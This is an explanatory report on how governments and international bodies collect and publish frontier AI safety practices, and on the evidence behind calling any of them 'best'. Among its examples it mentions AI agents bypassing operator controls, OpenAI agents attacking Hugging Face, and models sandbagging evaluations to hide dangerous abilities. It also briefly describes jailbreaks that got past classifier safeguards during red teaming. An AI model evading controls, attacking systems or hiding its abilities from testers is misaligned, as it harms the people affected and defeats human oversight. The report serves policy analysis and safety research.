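# Best practices in AI safety: how governments and intergovernmental bodies collect them and turn them into guidance

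## Who collects AI safety practices, and what they publish

Best practices in AI safety are methods that governments, researchers and companies put forward as good ways to keep highly capable AI models from causing harm. Since 2023, governments and intergovernmental bodies have collected and published these methods. Some documents only list what companies already do. Others summarise research, recommend particular steps or explain how to comply with a law. Many use the term "best practice", but the amount of evidence for the practices varies widely.

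### Basic terms

*Frontier AI* means general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. GPT-6 Astra, from the US company OpenAI, is an example from late 2026. Because the definition is relative, a model can drop out of the category when a better one appears. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests these models, spent its first year on systems likely to match or surpass the state of the art in general-purpose capability.

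A *developer* is an organisation, such as OpenAI, that trains frontier models. A *practice* is something a developer does or could do to reduce the risk from its models, such as attaching information to a picture to show that an AI system made it.

An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. For example, in AISI's Zero Energy test, the model has to attack a simulated computer network of a fictional company that holds sensitive research. AISI needed five months to build the test. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours without human help, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* (2026). The simulated company had no human defenders, so the result is better evidence of the model's skill than of its chances against a well-guarded network.

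In *red teaming*, testers act as attackers and try to make a model or its protections fail. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts at AISI who tried to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make a biological weapon. The chatbot refused, and the experts then used a custom algorithm. The chatbot's refusal is an example of a *safeguard*, a measure that stops a model's dangerous abilities from leading to harm.

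A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on how it will assess and manage severe risks from its models. Anthropic, another US developer, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. Such policies usually contain *capability thresholds*, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer says it will add safeguards or stop. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found thresholds in every policy it studied for the original 2024 edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). These thresholds covered abilities such as helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks and automating AI research. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), recent models crossed thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and their developers responded with stronger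 deployment and security protections.

### Why governments started in 2023

In 2023, the companies that trained frontier models held most of the knowledge about the models' safety. Developers did their own safety research, but the UK Government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* noted that this research followed "no common standard in quality or consistency" and argued that governments could not write effective policy until they understood the technology better. Testing whether a model would help an attacker, however, can require secret national security knowledge that only governments hold.

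There were also few rules in place. The EU was still negotiating its AI Act, and developers' voluntary safety promises gave outsiders little detail about what the companies did. In September 2023 the UK's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta did so the following month, as the UK government announced in *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*.

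The UK government published a list of AI safety practices in time for the first AI Safety Summit, which it hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, because participants needed a common starting point. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) drew on work by companies, academics and civil society groups. It was published alongside the company policies, so readers could compare a company's policy with the list and see what was missing.

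The UK Government stated that safety best practices "have not yet been established" for frontier AI, and that the list was not policy that anyone had to enact. Donelan called the list the start of a conversation.

Public opinion gave governments another reason to get involved. On the same day, the British government released a survey of nine countries. In seven of them, respondents chose an AI safety institute as the body they would most trust with overall responsibility for safe AI. The government was about to open such an institute, so it had a reason to publicise the finding, but the similar results across countries make it harder to dismiss as peculiar to Britain.

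### The main bodies

The UK founded AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It tests leading models before and after release, studies safeguards and advises governments. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* reported that some commentators objected to the new name because safety covers a broader range of concerns than security. In July 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* announced AISI's transfer to that department, which is at the centre of government.

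In the United States, this work falls to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurement methods and supports standards but does not regulate AI developers. Its AI centre has had three names in three years. It began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and shifted its focus towards competitiveness and foreign threats, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*.

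The US center has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since the autumn of 2026. Its latest name follows an executive order that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", instead of "AI". According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, the order defined SI as the same technologies that federal law already called artificial intelligence. "SI" in the title of a US guideline therefore does not indicate that the guideline covers a more advanced kind of system.

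CAISSI helps to write guidelines and best practices, makes voluntary testing agreements with developers and runs unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* also lists among its duties guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Combining this duty with safety work is unusual, and is relevant to how other countries receive the centre's advice. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that the centre's funding is about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget.

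The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It also organised the drafting of a code of practice that explains how developers can meet those rules. The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers days before the Bletchley summit. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, runs the scheme through which developers report how they apply the G7 code.

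The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together government institutes from the EU and nine countries, including the UK and the United States, to agree on methods for testing models. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and completed its first guidance document in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and assess the evidence for all governments. The United Nations (2026) expects the panel's first comprehensive report in 2027.

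### Kinds of document

These bodies publish research findings and recommendations in documents that look alike. The word "should" helps distinguish them. Research may show that one test finds more instances of dangerous behaviour than another. A statement that developers should run the better test is a *recommendation*, which adds a value judgement about how much cost and delay the extra safety is worth.

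Several documents deliberately avoid that step. The 2023 UK list is a *practice inventory*, which sets out what developers do and what experts propose without ranking the items by strength of evidence. An *evidence review* summarises research findings and how well established they are. The leading example is the International AI Safety Report, which independent experts write to inform policymakers. It makes no specific policy recommendations, according to the Australian Government's page on the *International AI safety report 2026*.

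Guidance recommends practices, but nobody has to follow it. In October 2026 NIST and two US security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for cases where an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) bypasses its operator's controls during training or testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists steps such as shutting down the unwanted behaviour, confirming containment before agents resume work and notifying the government.

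NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) followed a month later as a draft, open for public comment until 22 February 2027. *Uplift* is the help that a model gives people beyond what they already know. DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed in partnership with CAISSI, shows why uplift is difficult to measure. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the roughly 30 frontier models Scale tested were right about half the time, and that they usually answered even when they recognised that the chemistry could serve a harmful purpose. Those figures don't measure how much more a novice could do with the answers, and different testers could reasonably measure that in different ways.

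Committees in standards bodies write technical standards, and industry does much of the work. NIST supports this process. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes a NIST programme to encourage industry-led standards for AI agents and US leadership in international standards bodies.

| Kind of document | Who writes it | What it asserts | Does it say "should"? | Example |
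|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice inventory | A government or research body | Developers do these things, or experts propose them | Generally no; it offers items to consider | The UK Government's 2023 list |
| Evidence review | A panel of independent experts | Research has found this, with this much confidence | No | International AI Safety Report |
| Voluntary commitment | Developers, often with governments | The signatories will do these things | No; it says "we will" | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, 2024 |
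| Guidance | A public agency | This is a good way to do the job | Yes, without a penalty for ignoring it | The October 2026 incident practices from NIST and its partners |
| Code of practice | Experts, at a regulator's invitation | Following these steps is a way to meet a legal duty | It says what signatories "will" do | EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice |
| Technical standard | A committee in a standards body | A product or process that conforms has these features | Yes for advice; "shall" for requirements | ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI within an organisation |
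| Law | A legislature | Developers have this duty | No; it says "must" or "shall" | EU AI Act |

The order is approximate. A developer may feel more bound by a commitment it signed in public than by guidance it never agreed to, and a technical standard is voluntary until a law or contract requires it. Readers also can't tell what kind of document they have from the publisher's name alone. Besides its guidance, NIST has published NIST AI 800-4, a stocktake of current practices and challenges based on workshops with practitioners and a literature review.

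Practices can also move from one row to another. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) proposed that the institute (AISI) work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal standards, and said that AISI was not trying to impose requirements. A practice gains force when it moves from a list into a standard, but the move adds no evidence that the practice works. In a letter to the prime minister in November 2026, AISI wrote of current safety techniques that there was "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", as The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

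### Timeline

- 27 October 2023: The UK publishes its list of emerging practices, and six companies publish their safety policies.
- 1–2 November 2023: The UK hosts the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The UK and US safety institutes both date from this month.
- May 2024: Sixteen companies agree at the AI Seoul Summit to publish safety frameworks; METR counts four more that joined by December 2025.
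- January 2025: Independent experts publish the first full International AI Safety Report.
- February and June 2025: The UK and then the United States remove "safety" from the names of their institutes.
- July 2025: The European Commission publishes the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.
- July 2026: The UN panel releases its preliminary report on the 1st, and AISI announces the international network's first best practice document on the 23rd.
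- October 2026: AISI sets out its plan for technical best practice, and three US agencies issue ten practices for AI incidents.
- 24 November 2026: NIST opens its draft on evaluating uplift to public comment.
- 30 November 2026: The UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, calls for international agreement on AI guardrails. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* adds that AISI will publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami.

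## What makes a practice "best"

A *best practice* is a practice that someone claims works better than the known alternatives. That is a strong claim, and the UK government avoided it in 2023 by calling the items on its list "emerging". Readers can easily confuse the term with several neighbouring ones:

- *Common practice* is what most developers do. Anyone can check it by counting.
- *Emerging practice* looks promising and is gaining expert support, but nobody has shown that it works.
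- *Good practice* does the job acceptably or improves on what an organisation did before. Other methods may do the job better.
- A *technical standard* is a document that a recognised body approves after its members reach consensus. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) reviews its standards every five years, according to Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, so a standard can lag well behind the newest models.
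- *State of the art* means the most advanced methods available at a given date, and it can also serve as a legal test. The most advanced method may still work badly.

Scholars of public administration have argued about "best practice" for decades, because governments publish collections of best practices on many subjects. In *Best practices in public administration*, Jennings (2007) found no consensus on what counts as a best practice, how to identify one or even what to call it, and seldom any evidence that the practices are the best. Eugene Bardach, a policy scholar at Berkeley, prefers the term "smart practice", which he applies in *The Extrapolation Problem* (2004) to practices that appear to be cost-effective. The evaluation specialist Michael Quinn Patton would drop the word "best". In BetterEvaluation's *Impact Evaluation*, he recommends asking what works for whom, under what conditions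 and over what period.

A publisher can also keep the label but set stricter criteria for it. The EU's public health portal reserves it for measures that have been carried out in a real setting and assessed favourably for effectiveness, efficiency, ethics and fairness, according to *European public health best practice portal*. Under these criteria, a safety practice that a developer had only proposed would not qualify.

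### What the claim requires

Someone who calls a practice the best needs to compare it with alternatives, explain how it produces its result, and give a reason to expect the same result elsewhere.

Comparing practices is difficult. *"Best Practices" Research* (Bretschneider, Marc-Aurele and Wu, 2005) reviews statistical methods for doing so. One of these, data envelopment analysis, measures how efficiently each organisation turns its resources into results, relative to the others. It works well only when many organisations do similar work and researchers can measure the result. Frontier AI has few developers, and its most important result, the absence of a disaster, is hard to measure.

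Studying only successful organisations can't show what caused their success, because organisations that failed might have had the same traits. Jennings describes how Peters and Waterman picked high-performing companies for their 1982 business book *In Search of Excellence*, found eight traits that the companies shared, and concluded that the traits caused the success. Overman and Boyd (1994), in *Best Practice Research and Postbureaucratic Reform*, called the whole method of best practice research "self-validating". Veselý (2011), in *Theory and Methodology of Best Practice Research*, still found no settled way of doing such research.

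Luck makes it more misleading to judge practices only by the organizations that succeeded. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why Best Practices Often Fall Short* gives the example of paying chief executives in stock options, which encourages them to make bigger bets, with larger gains and larger losses. A researcher who looked only at the companies that gained would recommend stock options. Similarly, a developer with no serious accidents may be careful, or it may have taken large risks and been lucky so far.

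Grading organisations on their procedures doesn't solve the problem either. The Government Performance Project graded American governments on how well they managed money, staff and information. Jennings noted that its reports contained no evidence that governments with strong management produced better results. Grading developers on their safety frameworks raises the same question of whether those with higher grades cause less harm.

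Bardach suggests explaining how a practice works by completing a sentence that says it produces a lot of value for few resources "by taking advantage of" something. For red teaming, the sentence could end with "the developer's chance to attack the model before outsiders can". This ending also suggests that red teaming will fail when outsiders have more time, skill or people than the testers. Bardach observes that collections of best practices rarely mention such weaknesses.

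The last requirement is a reason to think that the practice will work in another setting. Bardach illustrates the difficulty with imaginary counties trying to prevent fires. Washington County requires a 15-foot gap between flammable shrubs and houses but hardly enforces the rule, because property owners object. Visitors from Jackson County conclude that regulation doesn't work, when it might have worked alongside a public education campaign. Lincoln County successfully funds fire prevention with a special charge on property owners. When Jackson County tries to copy the charge, angry owners block it. Bardach (2025) still holds that one place can start from another's experience, but must do much of the thinking and information-gathering itself.

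A practice can also be best for one goal and poor for another. Jennings gives the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which has to get products to market quickly and make sure they are safe. AI developers face a similar conflict. A three-month test before release may find more dangers than a one-week test, but it delays any safety improvements in the new model.

### Four grounds for the label

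People call an AI safety method "best" because many developers use it, experts endorse it, it works in a similar industry, or someone has shown that it reduces harm.

Wide use of a method shows that it is feasible and that developers can accept its cost, but not whether it prevents harm. Developers may have copied one another, or chosen the method because it is cheap and looks good to outsiders.

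Expert endorsement shows that people who know the subject find a method convincing, and its value depends on their reasons. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* is based on interviews and workshops with safety experts at the Forum's member firms, which develop frontier models. The Forum recommends wording each test request in several ways, because small changes in wording can greatly change a model's score. Outsiders can check this by running the test themselves with different wordings. The Forum also admits that there is "little scientific consensus" on how to evaluate particular safety concerns. Because its experts work for the companies whose tests they advise on, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts.

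Success in a similar industry shows that a method worked on that industry's products. Aviation rules, for example, limit catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours, which Ziosi and colleagues equate to about one in 114,155 aircraft operating years. Whether such a method suits AI depends on how AI differs from those products. The ISO standard for medical devices requires a manufacturer that reuses the risk analysis of a similar device to first evaluate systematically how the differences could affect hazards. Some AI developers also rely on results from comparable models, but Ziosi and colleagues found it unclear whether those developers make the same check.

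Of these grounds, only a demonstrated reduction in harm directly supports the claim that a practice works. Even then, the result applies only to the harms researchers measured, in the models and organisations they studied. The word "best" is justified only if the researchers also tested the alternatives.

A practice can be popular without any evidence that it works. Suppose every developer holds a release meeting, where senior staff read a two-page summary of the safety tests and vote on whether to release the model. Experts like the meetings, and other industries hold similar ones, but nobody has checked whether they stop dangerous releases.

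Suppose a developer picks half its models at random and has an outside team repeat their safety tests without seeing the first results. Over several years, the retested models cause half as many serious incidents as the rest. But the repeat tests delay each release by three months, so no developer adopts them, including the one that ran the trial.

A survey of what developers do would include the release meeting but not the repeat tests, even though there is much stronger evidence that the repeat tests reduce incidents. Developers don't use the tests because they consider them too expensive. That matters to anyone deciding whether to recommend the tests, but it doesn't change the result of the trial. The trial leaves other questions open, such as whether the tests would work at a smaller developer or whether a one-month version would work as well.

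### Red teaming: wide support, partial evidence

Red teaming has the first three grounds in its favour. Developers widely use it, experts in a 2023 survey supported it, and computer security specialists used it long before AI developers did. Whether it reduces harm depends on whether the testers find a weakness, the developer fixes it, the fix works against attacks that the testers didn't try, and real attackers then cause less harm than they otherwise would have.

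There is a good case that adversarial testing finds real weaknesses. A tester who gets a chatbot to give dangerous instructions has found one, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that testing only normal use would miss critical risks. But finding weaknesses reduces harm only if the developer acts on them.

There is also some evidence that developers can make attacks harder. In early 2025 Anthropic reported on its *Constitutional Classifiers*, filters that check what users send to a model and what the model produces. In a test with 10,000 computer-generated attack prompts, 86% succeeded without the filters and 4.4% with them. Anthropic then invited the public to attack a protected model, and within about a week a participant found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past a model's safeguards on many forbidden questions. The first result is evidence for the filters more than for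 red teaming, which served mainly to measure them. The public test shows why one group of testers' failure to break a model is weak evidence that the model is secure.

Collman, Rogero and Brewer are more pessimistic about fixes. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, they write that protections against jailbreaks tend to fail within days or even minutes of a model's public release, and that there is no principled reason to expect this to change. If they are right, red teaming helps developers find weaknesses faster than it helps remove them. It would still be useful to a developer willing to delay a release because of the findings.

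Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' safety frameworks often present red teaming both as a way to discover new risks and as a way to test whether safeguards hold. A team could be good at one and poor at the other, and the frameworks often don't describe how the teams work. This makes the claim that red teaming is best practice too vague to test. Researchers could check a more specific claim, such as "Ten specialists with two weeks find more jailbreaks than an automated tool at the same cost."

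The evidence supports calling red teaming a good way to find weaknesses. A fall in successful test attacks is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how much harm red teaming has prevented outside the tests.

### Pausing: what a broken pledge can show

The UK's 2023 list also included preparing to pause development if safeguards are missing. A developer can plan for a pause, promise to pause, or stop work, and Anthropic's record shows that doing one doesn't always mean doing the others.

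Anthropic's original policy included a commitment to "proactively plan for a pause in scaling", which meant managing its finances so that it could afford to pause training. Collman and colleagues found that Anthropic had removed this commitment by March 2025, although it still promised to pause if it could not implement the required safeguards. Of the five developers whose frameworks they reviewed, only Anthropic had ever included such planning.

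Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless paused some training that summer. OpenAI stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

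Anthropic's decision to withdraw its promise to pause shows that an unconditional promise is hard to keep when competitors have made no similar promise, but it doesn't prove that pausing doesn't work. Bardach's Jackson County visitors made a similar mistake when they took weak enforcement as proof that a rule was useless.

Competition also affects how much good a pause does. If one developer stops and its rivals carry on, the pause prevents accidents at that developer but may do little about the risk from everyone else. It could increase the total risk if the rivals are less careful. A joint pause would avoid this problem. So "pausing" covers at least two practices, pausing alone and pausing jointly, and evidence about the first may not apply to the second.

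The summer pauses show that large developers can stop some training at short notice, and that Anthropic would do so without its old promise. They don't show whether stopping reduced harm, which depends on what the developers fixed in the meantime and what would have happened if training had continued. The pauses also lasted only weeks and covered only part of the companies' work, so they are a poor test of the long, expensive pause that Anthropic once planned to be able to afford.

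### The argument that no practice is "best" yet

Some of these problems could apply to every frontier AI safety practice. The argument runs as follows:

1. Calling a safety practice "best" means claiming that it reduces harm more than the alternatives do.
2. To support the claim, someone must observe less harm where developers use the practice than where they use an alternative, with other conditions similar.
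3. The most severe harms are rare, so there are too few cases to compare.
4. The practices are new and the models keep changing, so even a good record may describe models that developers no longer use.
5. Developers differ, so a difference in their results may have another cause, and a practice that suits one may not suit another.
6. Therefore, no frontier AI safety practice has yet earned the word "best".

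Rare harms make it hard to judge whether a practice works. Suppose, for illustration, that each developer has a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe and that a practice halves this chance. If ten developers use the practice for a decade and ten others don't, we would expect an average of half a catastrophe in the first group and one in the second. The chance of a decade with no catastrophe would be about 61% with the practice and 37% without it. A clean record is common either way, so even ten years of one would be weak evidence that the practice worked.

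Developers also differ from one another. Ziosi and colleagues point out that frontier AI is the main product of Anthropic and OpenAI, while Google, Microsoft and Meta develop it alongside many other products. Giving one safety officer the authority to decide, for example, may work differently in a large company with many divisions.

#### Measuring something other than catastrophe

The second premise is the weakest, because researchers don't always need to observe the final harm. Doctors prescribe drugs that lower blood pressure partly because high blood pressure leads to strokes. AI researchers can likewise measure how often attacks succeed, how many deliberately planted flaws a test finds, or how long a developer takes to shut down a misbehaving agent. These events are frequent enough to compare, and researchers can repeat the measurements whenever a new model appears.

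It is hard to show that the measurement predicts the harm. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers rarely make clear how their test results translate into the likelihood or severity of real-world harm. Collman and colleagues add that an evaluation can show that a model has an ability, but failing to find the ability doesn't prove that the model lacks it. A highly capable model might even *sandbag*, or deliberately do worse on a test than it could. A method that finds the most dangerous abilities in today's models could therefore miss them in a later model that is better at hiding them.

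#### Borrowing from safety engineering

Aviation has the same problem with rare accidents, so its engineers use methods such as *fault tree analysis* to assess an aircraft's safety without waiting a billion hours. They start with an accident, work backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and estimate its probability from the failure rates of individual parts, which fail often enough to measure.

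This way of reasoning has been tested, but to apply it to AI, engineers need to know the important ways a system can fail and whether those failures are independent. Two filters that each miss 1% of attacks will together miss one in 10,000 if their failures are independent, but may miss nearly 1% if the same trick defeats both. Ziosi and colleagues report that researchers have done little to explore whether techniques such as fault tree analysis apply to frontier AI.

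Ziosi's group, led from the University of Oxford, also compared safety engineering with what developers now do. They set the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta beside international standards for managing risk, and found gaps on both sides:

| Question | Safety frameworks | Risk management standards |
|---|---|---|
| Which risks count? | Mostly a fixed list of catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks | A process for finding risks, including their sources and possible effects |
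| When is a risk too high? | When a model reaches a capability threshold, often with little explanation of why the threshold is there | When it exceeds criteria based on likelihood and consequences |
| How should staff analyse it? | Mainly by evaluating the model | By combining several techniques and stating the uncertainty |
| What do they add? | Features made for frontier AI, such as early signs that trigger deeper tests, and outside testing | Terms and procedures that other industries have used for decades |
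| Main weakness | Important reasoning is missing or unclear | Often abstract, and written without frontier AI in mind |

The researchers recommend combining the two. Their comparison helps identify steps missing from the documents, but it doesn't measure whether developers that follow them have fewer accidents. A framework that met every standard could still rely on an evaluation that misses a dangerous ability.

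#### The charge of unwarranted confidence

Collman and colleagues think the missing steps reveal a deeper problem. After reviewing five frameworks dated between December 2023 and March 2025, they concluded that developers had written as if they understood the risks much better than they did. They wrote their critique for a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, but they speak only for themselves.

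Part of the critics' evidence is the frameworks' wording. Anthropic wrote that its current safety measures were appropriate for all its models, and the critics would insert "we believe". They found similar statements in the frameworks of Google DeepMind and Meta, where the developers treated test results as facts about what a model could do. None of the five frameworks described a process for estimating the probability of a catastrophe before and after safeguards. The critics contrast this with the petroleum industry, where accident investigators try to document risks that a company did not know about. Managers must then formally accept those risks or plan for them.

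One example is harder to dismiss as loose wording. Anthropic required its staff to make a compelling case that none of the threats it hadn't evaluated posed a substantial risk. But it left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it didn't yet understand the danger well enough. The critics reply that a poorly understood danger can't be assumed to be small, so Anthropic would have needed to show that the risk from persuasion was low.

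The critics argue that publishing numbers for the risk of an AI catastrophe would let other people challenge the reasoning behind them. They accept that the numbers would be uncertain. One objection is that any number would be a guess, and that a precise guess might give even more false confidence. Their argument is fair if developers also publish how they reached the numbers and how wide the uncertainty is.

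Collman and colleagues read only public documents, so they may have missed estimates that developers don't publish, and developers have since revised some of the frameworks. The critics also believe that extinction-level disasters from frontier research are very likely, which many readers will not accept. But their complaint about missing reasoning doesn't depend on that belief. Ziosi and colleagues, who were hopeful about improving the frameworks, also found that developers rarely justified their thresholds or explained how uncertainty affected them. The two groups disagree more about the remedy. Ziosi and colleagues would accept thresholds without numbers if developers gave good reasons for them, whereas Collman and colleagues want estimates of the total risk.

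#### Settling for "best available"

Another reply to the argument is to claim only that a practice is the "best available", meaning that it does better than the other known options on the evidence so far. Suppose two testing methods cost the same and one finds twice as many planted flaws in current models. A government can reasonably call that one the best available method for finding those flaws without proving that it has prevented a catastrophe. It can also give the date and the models tested, and change its advice when a better method appears.

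This reply works for narrow claims, so the argument against "best" does not justify rejecting every ranking of safety practices. The argument does succeed against the unqualified label, which suggests that a practice reduces severe harm at any developer and will keep doing so as models improve. The evidence for red teaming and pausing does not support a claim that broad.

The best available practice may still not be good enough, just as the best lock in a shop may not stop a skilled burglar. Which practice is best can also depend on which alternatives people consider. A developer may compare two sets of safeguards for a new model and choose the stronger one, but Collman and colleagues would add the option of not training the model at all. If even the stronger safeguards leave too much risk, using them may be the best way to release the model but a worse decision than not training it.

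## How governments list what developers do

A government needs to know which practices are available before it can choose the best one. A practice inventory lists them in one place, and the fullest example is the UK's 2023 *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. Readers can easily mistake such a list for evidence that the practices work, partly because governments and developers borrow ideas from each other.

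### How the UK made its list

Michelle Donelan asked developers to publish their safety policies in nine areas, and the UK Government used the same nine areas as the headings of its own list. The government's page links to the six policies published that October and now also to one from a seventh company, Inflection.

The companies wrote about the same nine topics because the government had asked them to, so a match between a company's policy and the list doesn't show that the company had decided for itself that those topics were the important ones.

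To fill in the headings, UK officials consulted nine organisations and four Oxford academics, who suggested practices, discussed research questions or commented on drafts. The organisations included the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology. The developers that were publishing policies also saw the document before its release.

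Consulting such different groups made it less likely that officials would miss a major idea. But the government didn't record who suggested each item, so readers can't tell whether an item had broad support or came from one contributor. It also didn't say whether the companies asked for changes to the draft.

### The nine processes

Officials sorted the suggestions into nine "processes", which together contain 42 groups of practices. Several of them concern *model weights*, the numbers that a model learns during training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's permission.

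| Process | Groups of practices | Example | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Responsible capability scaling | 7 | Decide in advance how much risk would trigger extra safeguards | New to the list, though several developers had started |
| 2. Model evaluations and red teaming | 4 | Let outside testers examine a version without safeguards | July 2023 commitments |
| 3. Model reporting and information sharing | 3 | Give governments details of a model before training it | July 2023 commitments |
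| 4. Security controls, including securing model weights | 8 | Check the security of suppliers | July 2023 commitments |
| 5. Reporting structure for vulnerabilities | 3 | Give outsiders a clear way to report jailbreaks | July 2023 commitments |
| 6. Identifiers of AI-generated material | 3 | Explore watermarks that survive editing | July 2023 commitments |
| 7. Prioritising research on risks posed by AI | 4 | Build tools that defend against a model's likely harms | July 2023 commitments |
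| 8. Preventing and monitoring model misuse | 6 | Be ready to withdraw a model quickly | Added by the government |
| 9. Data input controls and audits | 4 | Look for weapons information in training data | Added by the government |

Six of the nine items on the UK's list repeat voluntary commitments that leading AI companies made at the White House in July 2023. The UK mostly added detail to these. For example, the companies had promised to test their models, and the list describes when to test, what to test for and how much access to give outside testers.

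The UK Government added the last two processes because it thought that managing the risks would probably take more than the companies had promised. In doing so, it was suggesting practices as well as describing them. Responsible capability scaling was not among the six commitments either, but the government noted that several developers were already implementing it.

A practice could therefore be listed because companies had promised it, because a few already did it, or because the government thought existing promises fell short. None of these reasons involves testing whether the practice reduces harm.

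### Inside responsible capability scaling

In the first process, responsible capability scaling, a developer decides in advance which dangers would make it act and what it would do. A developer that waits until a dangerous model exists will make those decisions under commercial pressure.

Suppose a developer is about to train a model that it expects to be much better than its last one at finding flaws in software. The seven groups of practices would apply as follows:

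1. *Assess the risks.* The developer studies its earlier models, asks experts for forecasts and considers unlikely but severe harms. It starts before training, because thieves could steal even a model that it never releases. It repeats the assessment when the model changes, for example when it gains access to new tools.
2. *Set risk thresholds.* The developer decides that it won't release a model that significantly increases the risk of cyberattacks. It then chooses specific test results that would show that a model had reached this point. It can also set a lower "buffer" threshold, so that it acts before the model becomes dangerous.
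3. *Commit to safeguards for each threshold.* The developer states which filters and security measures it will add, and checks how much risk remains afterwards. It informs the government when a model reaches the threshold and again before release.
4. *Match the safeguards to the stage of use.* Letting 50 employees use the model is less risky than giving it internet access and selling it to the public. Publishing the weights is riskier still, because the developer can't take them back. The developer therefore starts with small releases that it can reverse.
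5. *Prepare to pause.* The developer warns customers that it might reduce their access, and plans how to limit the disruption.
6. *Share the method.* It tells governments and other developers which tests it runs, who runs them and how it checks its safeguards.
7. *Make people accountable.* The board approves the policy, named individuals answer for key decisions, and outsiders check that the company follows its own rules.

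The groups depend on one another. A threshold does little good if nobody has agreed what happens when a model reaches it. The same is true of a promised safeguard if the only person who checks it is the manager who wants to release the model.

The second group is the hardest to put into practice. The government wanted thresholds clear enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached one. But it thought no set of tests was likely to detect every risk reliably, so it suggested that developers also consider forecasts, surprising behaviour in open-ended testing and warnings from other companies. These sources may reveal dangers that the tests miss, but observers are more likely to disagree about what they mean.

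The UK list refers to *risk thresholds*, while most developers now write about *capability thresholds*. A risk threshold limits how much risk the developer will accept. Developers can't measure that risk directly, so they watch for an ability that could create it. But the risk also depends on how the model is deployed. A model that is good at hacking poses less risk on a locked-down computer with ten users than on the open internet with ten million.

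### The list's limits

The UK Government called its list a "potential menu" for a very small number of companies. It did not require any of the measures or recommend a particular combination of them. It warned that some might prove technically infeasible or undesirable, and that there were valuable measures nobody had yet considered.

It also described the limits of some practices. Moderately skilled attackers can easily get around some watermarks. Removing weapons information from training data doesn't always stop a model from inferring it. Companies often pay outsiders to report software flaws, but this is harder to do for AI models because developers may not know how to fix the reported flaws.

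These warnings help, but the government didn't grade every item in the same way. It noted that watermarks have known weaknesses but said nothing comparable about board approval of a safety policy. The lack of a warning doesn't show that board approval has better evidence behind it.

The wording could also mislead, because many practices are written as instructions, such as "Give external evaluators sufficient time." A reader who skips the introduction and goes straight to the section on testing could easily mistake the list of options for official guidance.

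The government described its research only as "extensive". It didn't explain where officials looked for practices, what criteria they used to select them, which suggestions they rejected or how strong the evidence was. The document has seven footnotes for its 42 groups of practices.

The government listed practices that some developers already used alongside ideas that academics and civil society groups were still considering, and seldom marked which were which. So readers can't use the list to find out basic facts, such as how many developers let outside testers examine a model before release.

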